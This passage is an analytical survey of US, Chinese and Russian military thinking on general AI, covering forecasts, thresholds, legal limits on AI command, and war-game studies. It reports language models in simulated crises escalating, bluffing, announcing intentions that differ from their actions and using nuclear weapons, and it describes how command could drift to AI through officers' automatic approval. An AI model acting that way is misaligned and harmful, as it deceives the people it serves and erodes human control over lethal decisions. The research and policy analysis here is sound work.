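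- Courts would not know whom to punish for a machine's war crime. Some specialists would blame the commander, but Burenok doubts that this is right, because a commander cannot control such a system, especially one with strong AI.
- Hackers might corrupt the system. Some specialists think strong AI could defend itself, but Burenok replies that nobody can show this, since strong AI does not exist.
- A machine close to the human mind might go mad, as people do, under jamming, explosions or damage from bullets.
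- Strong AI could improve itself, and it is unclear how designers could keep its development within acceptable limits.
- Soldiers might stop improving their skills if AI solved most of their problems, and strong AI could take away humanity's reason to develop at all.

The concern about madness relies heavily on an analogy. Damage can make a computer behave strangely, but nothing in the article shows that this would resemble mental illness. The other concerns are similar to those of American and Chinese authors, including Rong and Hu in *PLA Daily*. Burenok also dismissed the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a declaration of good intentions with no mechanism for carrying them out.

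His two articles are compatible. In the first, he advised against building an AI with a person's range of abilities, and in the second he considered what could go wrong if someone built one anyway. He did not propose a way of fighting with strong AI in either article.

Other Russian authors deny that AI could ever match people. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Armament and Economics*, that AI derives from human intelligence and so cannot in principle surpass it. They write that AI has no self-awareness, creative insight or soul, and that it works within one subject area or a limited group of them.

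Buravlev and Vetoshkin are wrong to conclude that AI cannot surpass human intelligence just because it derives from it. Chess programs beat the people who write them, and AI models have since solved mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Buravlev and Vetoshkin accept that AI can outdo the average person in a particular subject, because experts from many fields help to build it. Their argument that AI cannot set its own goals is stronger. In the system they describe, a person writes the "base of goals", including the limits the machine must stay within. American law reflects a similar assumption in the phrase "human-defined objectives".

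These two authors have doubts about strong AI, but they call falling behind in military AI the greatest threat to national security. They want planners to decide what AI-equipped weapons should look like over the next five to ten years. They would also change how units that receive such weapons are staffed, a subject that Puranen and Kukkola say Russians hardly discuss.

Alexander Nemchenko's *Artificial Intelligence or Machine Learning* (2023) is even more dismissive. In these slides for a research centre linked to the Russian foreign ministry's university and the air-defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey, he compares AI to "Star Wars", Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme, which he calls a geopolitical "bluff". On this view, an opponent might talk about AI to lure Russia into wasting money.

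These writers disagree about whether strong AI is possible, but none of them plans for an army that has it. Puranen and Kukkola's finding therefore holds for general AI, though "just a tool" understates how much change some Russians expect from narrower systems. In China, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng expect general AI to command whole formations one day, and none of the Russians offers a similar vision.

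### Why Russian authors are more cautious

The war in Ukraine is one possible reason for this caution. Puranen and Kukkola think it has turned Russian attention back to winning large conventional wars, at least for now. Burenok's 2024 article on the war's lessons for weapons covers artillery, armoured vehicles and drones. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, Ukraine's use of American AI to decode and translate intercepted Russian messages encouraged Moscow to invest more in its own AI. But a ministry at war wants tools it can use at the front within months, which favours narrow AI.

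However, the war cannot be the original cause, because Burenok rejected broad AI systems ten months before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and the assumptions in Puranen and Kukkola's study draw heavily on articles from 2021 and earlier.

A shortage of advanced chips may matter more to what Russia can build. The 2019 strategy called for Russian processors to match the world's best in speed and energy efficiency by 2024. The revised version instead refers to "new challenges" from the restrictions that "unfriendly countries" imposed in 2022 and 2023, TASS reported. Vladimir Prikhvatilov, of Russia's Academy of Military Sciences, said in January 2024 that Russia had "virtually no chances" of catching up with China or the United States in AI.

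The shortage explains why a Russian planner would not promise to build general AI, but not why so few Russian authors consider facing an enemy that has it. A country that expects its rivals to build general AI first has more reason to study that problem. The shortage also does not fully explain Burenok's position, since he thought broad systems were a poor use of effort for anyone.

Soviet habits of thought fit the evidence better, since they explain the interest in automating command, the coefficients and the close link to procurement. In Buravlev and Vetoshkin's article, for example, an AI system consists of a database, a knowledge base, a set of rules for drawing conclusions and an interface, the same design as the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Nine of the 14 works in their reference list appeared before 2010. Soviet AI research was also based in a council on cybernetics, the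 science of control, so Russian officers inherited the idea that intelligent machines exist to help someone control something.

But Chinese military theory has Marxist roots too, and it led to a much bolder view of AI. Part of the difference may be political. Party leaders have told PLA authors that a new form of war is coming, so an officer who writes about it is following the official line. Russian authors have no such instruction. Puranen and Kukkola also point to China's position as a rising power, which could gain from a technology that upset the military balance. Russia has more to lose because its status depends heavily on nuclear weapons. Puranen and Kukkola think Russia's growing dependence on Chinese technology could spread Chinese ideas about AI among its officers, although they expect Russian traditionalism to resist them.

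## The dates and thresholds each side gives

None of the laws, directives and public strategies described so far sets a date for general AI. Officials in all three countries set dates for budgets, reports and military modernisation. The dated forecasts come from individual officers and scholars, and most are about drones and robots. These writers also disagree about what would count as general AI, so two of them could predict it for the same year but mean different systems.

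### Two Chinese timetables

Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng include general AI in a partly dated sequence. In a 2021 book, which Puranen and Kukkola summarise, they divide intelligentized warfare into three phases:

- In the "germinating" phase, AI takes over many routine tasks, such as analysing intelligence. This phase peaks by 2030.
- In the "developed" phase, around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms fight with less and less involvement from their commanders.
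- In the "mature" phase, general AI takes charge of whole formations and decides for itself how to design and conduct operations. Hu and Sun place this in the distant future and give no year.

In this sequence, machines do a clerk's work first, then a soldier's, and finally a general's. Language models have not developed in that order. By 2026 a single model could summarise intelligence, prove theorems and draft a plan of operations. Hu and Sun did not expect even small autonomous swarms until the 2050s, so a headquarters might have software with some of a general's skills decades before then.

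Cai Mingchun and Lü Shoukun published a much faster timetable in a Chinese defence technology journal in February 2017. The Japanese security analyst Yoshikazu Watanabe describes it in *中国のAI軍事革命（智能化戦争への挑戦）* (2025). In the elementary stage, up to 2020, the armed forces would use AI mainly in equipment, for instance to guide missiles more precisely and help officers make decisions. In the intermediate stage, up to 2030, many kinds of highly autonomous unmanned systems would operate jointly with one another and closely with crewed ones. By 2045 the government would manage all its resources with AI, and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in networks would coordinate quickly.

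Cai and Lü put highly autonomous operations about twenty years earlier than Hu and Sun do. This may be partly because Cai and Lü set aims for each stage, and people tend to choose ambitious dates for aims, while Hu and Sun estimate when things will happen. Watanabe judged in early 2025 that the PLA was still in the elementary stage, which should have ended five years earlier, and doubted that it would complete the intermediate stage by 2030. Even the 2045 stage, as Watanabe describes it, would not need general AI, because many specialised programs with good communication links could do the coordinating.

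Other Chinese authors who foresee machines in command are even vaguer about when this will happen. According to Iida, Li Minghai says neural networks must advance further before machines make strategic decisions without human involvement, but gives no year. The minority in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample who think machines will completely replace people expect this to happen "over time".

### What China's official dates measure

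China's official dates are more precise, but they do not concern general AI. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 sets out steps for 2020, 2025 and 2030, summarised in China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The PLA's dates come mostly from Xi's speech to the Party congress in October 2017, quoted in the China report by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS, 2021). Beijing added the 2027 goal in 2020, according to Stokes's testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2024). The 2025 AI+ plan also sets targets, which readers could mistake for forecasts.

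| Year | Official aim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI keeps pace with the world's advanced level; PLA mechanisation basically complete | Rank among countries; equipment |
| 2025 | A significant breakthrough in basic AI theory | Research results |
| 2027 | Faster combined progress on mechanisation, informatization and intelligentization; 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices | Pace of change; adoption |
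| 2030 | China generally leads the world in AI theory, technology and application; 90 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices | Rank among countries; adoption |
| 2035 | Modernisation of the armed forces basically complete | Overall state of the forces |
| Mid-century | "World-class forces" | Not clearly defined |

China's 2030 goal for AI is to be ahead of other countries, so it could meet the goal with only narrow programs if everyone else's were worse, or build a general AI in 2029 and still miss it because the United States had a better one. The 2025 step could include research on general AI, which the plan mentions once in its passage on theory, but a breakthrough in theory would not require a working system.

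Beijing's 2027 goal is to "accelerate" three kinds of modernisation at once, which a force can do without reaching any particular level. Under Stokes's broad definition of intelligentization, even a better target-recognition program would count as progress. In the introduction to Rong and Hu's essay in *PLA Daily translation*, the translator calls the AI+ plan "diffusion-first industrial policy".

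Mid-century is the date most likely to involve general AI. NIDS noted in 2021 that Xi's administration had not presented a concrete vision of "world-class forces". Wang and colleagues describe the PLA's most ambitious goal for mid-century as matching or exceeding US military capabilities. If the United States had general AI by then, the PLA would need it too, or a way to counter it. Beijing did not have to predict general AI to set this goal, but the goal could come to include it without being rewritten.

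### Russian dates for robots and weapons

Russian military scholars expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop, according to Puranen and Kukkola, who cite articles from 2021 and 2023. Counting from those years gives 2031 to 2038. The scholars they cite distinguish these robots from older ones by their ability to choose a target, act against it independently and work in groups. This is a threshold of autonomy, and a narrow system that can only hunt vehicles could meet it.

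The state armament programme that gives priority to AI has firmer dates, 2027 to 2033, but these are the years in which the ministry planned to buy weapons. If the 10-to-15-year estimate is right, some of the robots would be ready only after it ended, so much of the AI in the programme would have to be simpler.

A Chinese author cited by Puranen and Kukkola estimated that unmanned systems would make up 30 per cent of Russia's forces by 2025 and 60 per cent of America's by 2030. In an English-language paper, the PLA colonel Liu Xiaoguang reports the 30 per cent figure as a Russian target. It is hard to tell whether Russia met it, because the share depends on whether one counts vehicles, firepower or missions. An army could also meet such a target with remote-controlled drones that contain no AI.

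Puranen and Kukkola give no Russian date for strong AI, and Russia's 2019 national strategy sets none. This fits Burenok's view that there is no sense in building such a machine, which leaves little reason to predict when somebody will. The defence ministry's unpublished 2022 concept may include a date.

### American deadlines and personal forecasts

The Pentagon's dates are deadlines for officials. Hegseth wanted demonstrations by July 2026 and new commercial models within 30 days of their release, and the committee on general AI must report by January 31, 2027. That report could include an official estimated date for general AI but is not required to, and the committee could put any estimate in the classified annex.

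Individual officers and officials have made bolder forecasts. General Milley's forecast, made in 2023, also concerns robots and covers almost the same period as the Russian estimate. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) expects general AI in "the next decade or less". Zweibelson directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command but writes in a personal capacity.

Zweibelson's forecast contains two thresholds. The article equates general AI with superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds people in every useful field, which makes "a decade or less" a bold prediction. But Zweibelson also expects the world to enter "AGI territory" quickly once AI can write a doctoral dissertation that competes with human ones. Thousands of copies could then write dissertations in every subject and use the new knowledge to improve the AI. Writing a competitive dissertation is a much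 lower threshold than superintelligence, and Zweibelson relies on rapid self-improvement to get from one to the other.

*Humanity's Last Order*, a Small Wars Journal essay from August 2026, argues that in conflicts after 2030 AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any country that keeps people in control will lose. The subtitle includes the words "Age of AGI", but the date refers to when people will be removed from decisions, not when AGI will arrive. A fast but narrow air-defence system could fulfil part of the prediction.

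| Author | Standing of the text | Written | Forecast | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Lü | Journal article | 2017 | Autonomous joint operations by 2030; all forces closely coordinated by 2045 | Crewed and unmanned forces work as one |
| Hu and Sun | Book | 2021 | Routine tasks peak by 2030; small swarms around the 2050s; general AI at no stated date | AI commands whole formations |
| Russian scholars | Journal articles | 2021 and 2023 | Autonomous combat robots in 10 to 15 years | A robot chooses and attacks targets by itself |
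| Milley | Remarks by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 2023 | A third of advanced militaries robotic in 10 to 15 years | Share of the force |
| Rong and Hu | Essay in the PLA's official newspaper | January 2025 | General AI upsets ideas about war, at no stated date | Intelligence on a par with people |
| Zweibelson | Personal article | February 2026 | General AI in a decade or less | Exceeds people in all useful fields |
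| Small Wars Journal | Essay | August 2026 | AI controls decisive early engagements after 2030 | People leave the decision |

Only Zweibelson puts a date on general AI itself.

### Five thresholds and the models of December 2026

Strategists, lawmakers and researchers attach five kinds of conditions to general AI. Today's best models meet only some of them.

| Threshold | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| Matching people on tests | Hendrycks and colleagues; Senator Rounds, more loosely |
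| Doing work unaided | Chinese laboratories; Zweibelson, with the dissertation |
| Adapting to new conditions | Russia's 2019 strategy; Burenok |
| Improving AI itself | Representative Harrigan; Alibaba's Wu Yongming |
| Commanding forces | Hu and Sun; Li Minghai |

If general AI is defined by tests, whether it has arrived depends on how many a system must pass. GPT-6 Astra does better than most people at advanced mathematics and unfamiliar puzzle games, so anyone who used either as the only test would conclude that it has. Hendrycks and colleagues also require breadth, so under their definition brilliant mathematics cannot make up for a poor long-term memory. Rounds's phrase, "most cognitive tasks", sets a standard between these two. Today's models might meet it if one counted only written tasks, and fail if one counted everything a staff officer does in a week.

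The evidence on AI working without help is equally mixed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Solving an open problem can earn a mathematician a doctorate, so the model arguably passed Zweibelson's dissertation test in one subject less than eight months after the article appeared. Zweibelson had expected general AI to bring "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought, but nothing like that followed in the next two months, which suggests that success in one subject does not reliably predict the wider change.

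The results differ for other jobs. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that both models broke into a hardened simulated company network without help in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Yet no model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any of its office tasks. A cyber unit and a research office could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

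Whether a model can adapt depends on the period considered. GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of a new game while playing it, which is the flexibility that the Russian strategy requires of strong AI. But developers normally stop changing a model's internal numbers before they release it. After a month at the front, a lieutenant would have learned the sound of each enemy gun, while the model would retain only what the software around it had saved as notes. Such a model would also fail Burenok's test, which requires self-learning.

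AI now does a large share of the work of improving AI, under supervision. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. A planner whose threshold is AI that speeds up its own development would conclude that it has been met. AI still does not improve itself without people, but at this rate of change a planner would have to reassess that every few months.

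Command differs from the other four thresholds because it depends on permission as well as ability. Researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College, where Rong and Hu work, have built a "virtual commander" that imitates human commanders, including their flaws. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, reports that they gave it supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. They keep it in the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. The program already does in simulation what Hu and Sun reserve for their mature phase, and nothing in Chen's account suggests that it is a general AI. A government could prevent AI from reaching this threshold in the field by refusing permission, or let it do so immediately by putting even a bad program in command of a brigade.

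An intelligence agency that reports a rival's "AGI" would need to specify which of these conditions the rival has met. A minister might order a study in response to a model that passes examinations, but would have to respond very differently to news that a rival had put a model in charge of its missile forces, even if that model was less capable.

### What AI researchers expect

Some prominent AI researchers expect general AI sooner than almost any military author. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent and gave a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg has used the term to mean an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can.

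Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects full automation to take longer. In a debate recorded in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040, meaning that Erdil thinks it is as likely to come before that year as after. Erdil also saw about a 20 per cent chance that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029.

Legg and Erdil could both be right, because they are forecasting different things. A machine might match an ordinary person's thinking in 2027 and still leave electricians, nurses and infantry in work until 2040. In an army, Legg's machine could do many headquarters jobs, but people would still have to do physical work such as carrying shells. Even Erdil's date is about ten years earlier than the one Hu and Sun give for autonomous swarms.

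Forecasts by people who follow AI closely also change quickly. Zweibelson cites an older survey in which 41 per cent of experts thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Earlier in 2026, Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, November 2026). Legg's short forecast deserves some caution because he works for a company that sells AI, but Patel changed his mind after results that anyone could check.

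### Why military dates are later or missing

Armed forces tend to give dates for things they can buy. Legg's period ends on December 31, 2027, the day the Pentagon's committee on general AI expires. If the Pentagon started work now on a budget for general AI, it could not spend the money until about the end of 2028. Even an accurate two-year forecast is therefore almost useless to a procurement official. Milley and the Russian scholars both chose "ten to fifteen years", which is more convenient because it justifies research without disrupting today's programmes. That may be part of its appeal.

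Doctrine also tends to follow wars. NIDS describes how America's defeat of Iraq with high-tech weapons in 1991 shocked Chinese leaders. In 1993 they set the goal of winning "local wars under high-tech conditions", but the phrase did not appear in official documents until April 1995, which suggests that the military disagreed about it. Chinese leaders shifted the emphasis to information in 2004, after American campaigns in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Officers had a recent war to study each time, but nobody has fought a war with general AI, so cautious doctrine writers have no example to cite. Intelligentized warfare is a partial exception, since Xi endorsed the idea before any war had shown what it would look like, and it is also the concept that the PLA has left most vague.

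Military authors may also mean something different by arrival. Legg's date is for the first general AI, probably in a laboratory. Hu and Sun's dates are for machines that fight in wars, which an army must already have bought, tested and decided to rely on. An army might delay using even a capable system, since many of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study had misgivings about using AI in war if it was not trustworthy enough. If general AI appeared in 2027 and a cautious army took fifteen years to trust it with a formation, a military date of 2042 would be consistent with Legg's.

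The forecasts probably differ mainly because the texts were written at different times. Cai and Lü, Hu and Sun, and the earlier Russian articles all came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The two forecasts from 2026 are the boldest in the table, but both are American, while the oldest texts are Chinese and Russian. The table therefore cannot show whether Chinese and Russian officers are more cautious than Americans or simply wrote earlier. Rong and Hu still gave no date in 2025, which is slight evidence of caution, though their editors may have preferred to leave one out. Planners in all three countries may also have unpublished estimates. A Chinese or Russian forecast written after the mathematical results of late 2026 would be much better evidence than any of these older texts.

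## Whether command could pass to a general system

No public law or doctrine in the United States, China or Russia appears to let AI command forces in war, but the limits differ. American rules mainly cover weapons that choose their own targets and barely address planning software. China's Communist Party insists on commanding the army itself, and Russian theorists doubt that a machine could do a commander's job. AI could also end up in command without anyone authorizing it, if officers got used to approving whatever it proposed.

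### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone switches it on.

The wording does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An officer who sends a drone to hunt tanks for one hour and lets it pick its own targets may have exercised enough judgment if the area is an empty valley, but might not have if it is a town.

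The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense when the 2023 revision came out. But it requires extra approval from senior officials before formal development of most new autonomous weapons and again before fielding. Some Pentagon leaders had mistaken this review for a disguised ban, according to Lawfare, so the revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through it.

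The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. This matters a great deal for AI that changes every month. A contractor who replaced a drone's tank-finding program with a model that could also choose where to search would probably have to return for approval. The Pentagon's definitions of AI contain no such requirement.

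But a general AI could run a campaign without meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon. If it decided which river to cross and wrote the orders, and human crews found and shot the targets, the AI would not have selected or engaged any targets itself, even though its decisions might have determined whether a division survived.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that assigns targets to drones now often makes the lethal decision, so the directive should cover that software as well as the drones. This would close part of this gap by covering a system that sends a swarm after a missile launcher, but it would still miss the planner that picks the wrong river. CSIS also suggests covering any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is too broad because it would include the agent that schedules fuel for a tank brigade.

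### An overdue update and a new command

In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was September 3, but no new version seems to have become public by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had worried that the update would be rushed, and asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment (Gallego 2026).

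Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes closer to a rule about command than the directive does. It requires the Pentagon to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority. On an ordinary reading, that excludes machines. But for oversight of an AI system, the memorandum requires only that people can monitor it and correct it as needed. An AI could therefore direct a battle with a general watching and able to intervene.

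The administration has also resisted limits set by suppliers. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) recounts the dispute and reports a different approach in Congress, where the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules in June. The draft spells out what human judgment requires, including supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of how it selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets.

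Such rules need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the finding in October, and the office may have hired since. The Senate draft would give much of the testing to another office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

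The Pentagon is putting much more effort into fielding autonomous weapons. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that on September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be led by a four-star officer and join the 11 existing combatant commands. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and that the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. A new combatant command needs a statute, but the planners say Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass one.

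Despite its name, the command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons. A person will lead it, and its published mission gives AI no authority over people. The command could still make delegating decisions to AI more tempting, because one officer cannot direct thousands of drones individually.

### The Party's command of the army

PLA authors want decisions at machine speed, and some would let AI command air, missile and network defence. This could conflict with the Chinese Communist Party's claim to "absolute leadership" over the armed forces, which political commissars serve alongside commanders to enforce.

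In the near term, AI could help the Party. A division commander would find it harder to exaggerate his unit's readiness to Beijing if software read every maintenance record. Mayer argues that the PLA's 2020 textbook treats AI as a way to speed up central decisions, whereas Western armies emphasise mission command. Some of Mayer's other claims about the textbook go too far, but this one fits the PLA's hierarchy. Xi has also removed many of his most senior generals since 2023, and a leader who distrusts his officers has reason to want a second source of advice.

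Central control has military drawbacks. If every brigade waits for a plan from one system, the enemy can paralyse them all by jamming that system's links. Mayer adds that the Party may require AI to be politically reliable, and enforce this through its training data or filters on its answers. A model trained never to contradict a leader's judgement may not flag an invasion plan that won't work.

General AI would pose a more serious problem for the Party if it gained authority of its own. The Party controls officers through promotion, surveillance and punishment, none of which obviously works on a machine. Whoever could alter the model might also alter the orders that reach every unit, so its engineers could become more dangerous to the Party than any general. A capable AI that only advised commanders would probably strengthen the Party's control. Beijing therefore has a political reason,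 besides the ethical ones in Rong and Hu's essay, to keep AI below the commander, and hybrid intelligence lets it do so.

China's diplomatic positions leave more room for autonomous weapons than for machine commanders. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, Chinese diplomats defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that only weapons that were impossible to stop would count. A swarm with an off switch would not. In November 2024, however, Xi and Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

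### Why Russian theorists keep the commander

Russian armies follow the principle of *yedinonachaliye*, or sole command, under which one commander makes the decision and is responsible for it. An automated control system fits this principle easily because the commander still approves its proposals. If a machine made the decision itself, nobody would be responsible for it, which is one of the legal problems Burenok raised. He also thought combat situations vary too much for an algorithm to cover them all.

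In *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Gnatik (2024) explains how people could lose control even if they kept their posts. An operator often cannot see how an AI system reached its conclusion, so he cannot check it. AI weapons also leave him less time to understand the situation. He may still press the button, but he has little basis for refusing. Gnatik calls the removal of people from decisions the main threat in moving from robotic to intelligent weapons. She is a philosopher at a civilian university, so her view isn't military policy, but ten of the 22 works she cites come from *Voyennaya Mysl*.

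Soviet designers faced a similar choice over nuclear retaliation. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), they considered a fully automatic system that would launch the country's missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Instead they built Perimeter, which left the last step to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, because they did not trust a machine to confirm that an attack had happened.

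Russia is less cautious about automating individual weapons. CSIS reports that Russia's V2U drone has come closest to finding and attacking targets entirely by itself, but that nobody has yet fielded a drone that fully does so. At the United Nations, Russian diplomats have accepted that people should control such weapons but want each state to decide how. This fits Burenok's view that a weapon's limited task is easier to automate than command.

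### War games played by language models

Researchers have given language models command in simulated crises to see how they would use it. In the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional countries and put a copy of the same model in charge of each. On each of 14 simulated days, every leader could send messages and choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

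Rivera and colleagues tested five models and scored each action for escalation, giving −2 to a peaceful step, 28 to a violent one and 60 to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and they tended to build up arms even in games that began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear strike.

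Those models are now obsolete, but more capable ones have not reliably escalated less. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games, as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed. No model ever gave in, even when losing, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare.

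GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A general who had tested it only in open-ended exercises would have misjudged how it would behave in a crisis. Simulations are most useful for showing that a model's behaviour depends on details its users thought unimportant. They can also disprove a claim that a model would never escalate, because a single game in which it does so is enough.

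Good behaviour in a few games is much weaker evidence. Rivera and colleagues ran ten games for each model and starting situation. A model with a 26 per cent chance of launching a nuclear weapon in each game would still complete ten games without a launch about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The results also do not show how often AI would start a real nuclear war. The researchers wrote the rules, made nuclear strikes an option and decided what counted as winning. A model may treat the crisis as a game or a thriller, since its training data includes many of both, and nobody dies if it is wrong. A real government would also have advisers, allies and rival factions, and could wait for better information.

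*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by changes in the scenario. The experts were playing a game too, so their restraint is also imperfect evidence of how people would act in a real crisis.

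### The argument from speed

Many strategists think that war will become too fast for people to make the decisions. The August 2026 essay in *Small Wars Journal* rests on this argument. Others accept the premise but want a legal limit. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, agrees that autonomy helps commanders decide faster but asks Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The argument is stronger for some decisions than for others.

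Consider a ship under attack by a missile flying five metres above the sea. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is close. With the radar antenna at height *a* and the missile at height *m*, both in metres, the radar can first see it at a distance in kilometres of about

*d* = 4.12 × (√*a* + √*m*)

If the antenna is 20 metres up, *d* is about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers that in 31 seconds. Suppose the crew wants to destroy it at least five kilometres away, with an interceptor that flies equally fast. They must fire by the time the missile is ten kilometres away, about 20 seconds after it appears. If the radar needs five seconds to confirm the track, an officer has 15 seconds to decide. If eight missiles arrive together, the officer has less than two seconds for each.

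A person cannot usefully approve those shots one by one, but the captain can decide beforehand when to switch on automatic fire, in which directions and against what kinds of target. Directive 3000.09 already allows for this by exempting from the senior review supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. A narrow program is enough because the task is to track and hit fast objects.

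Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee good judgement when there is little time to decide. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

A campaign decision has a very different timetable. Suppose the enemy starts crossing a river and will have its tanks over in 24 hours. A corps commander must decide whether to send the reserve division, which is 120 kilometres away. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, recommends specifying which functions of a system are autonomous. The same approach works for the parts of a decision. The hours below are invented but plausible.

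| Step | Staff without AI | AI helps, commander decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and check reports | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Compare plans | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decide | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Write and send orders | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move the division | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total hours** | **28** | **14** | **12** |

The division arrives four hours late without AI and ten hours early with its help. Removing the commander saves only two more hours, because the division's pace depends mostly on trucks and bridges, which faster decisions do not speed up. Those two hours would matter if the deadline were 13 hours, but the commander could then decide in one hour instead of two.

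The argument from speed is stronger where forces don't have to move anything heavy. A cyberattack can spread through a network in minutes, and a swarm may need new instructions every few seconds. Even there, people can set the aims and limits in advance, as the ship's captain does. But a general AI might meet situations that nobody foresaw when setting those aims and limits, and an army would want a general AI for those situations.

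In the table's middle column, the AI has collected the reports, compared the plans and drafted the orders, so the commander spends two hours judging the AI's account of the situation. If its advice has been right fifty times, few officers will overrule it the next time, and even fewer will have practised planning without it. Command could pass to the AI in this way even if a general still signed every order. To guard against that, the corps could use some of the ten hours it has gained to have a small team work from the raw reports and draw up its own plan before seeing the AI's.

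## Whether the first country to have general AI would win

Some strategists think the first country to build general AI could gain a lead that no rival could close. Their argument is weakest when the rival has nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, because invading that country would still be extremely dangerous however good the invader's AI was. It is stronger for cyberattacks and short wars over limited territory, where a lead of a few months might matter.

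### How a lead might become decisive

The argument has five steps:

1. General AI does research much faster than people can, including research on AI.
2. Each AI helps to build a better one, so the leader pulls further ahead.
3. The leader turns its discoveries into new weapons or cyberattacks.
4. Rivals cannot find an answer in time.
5. The leader can then defeat or coerce any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.

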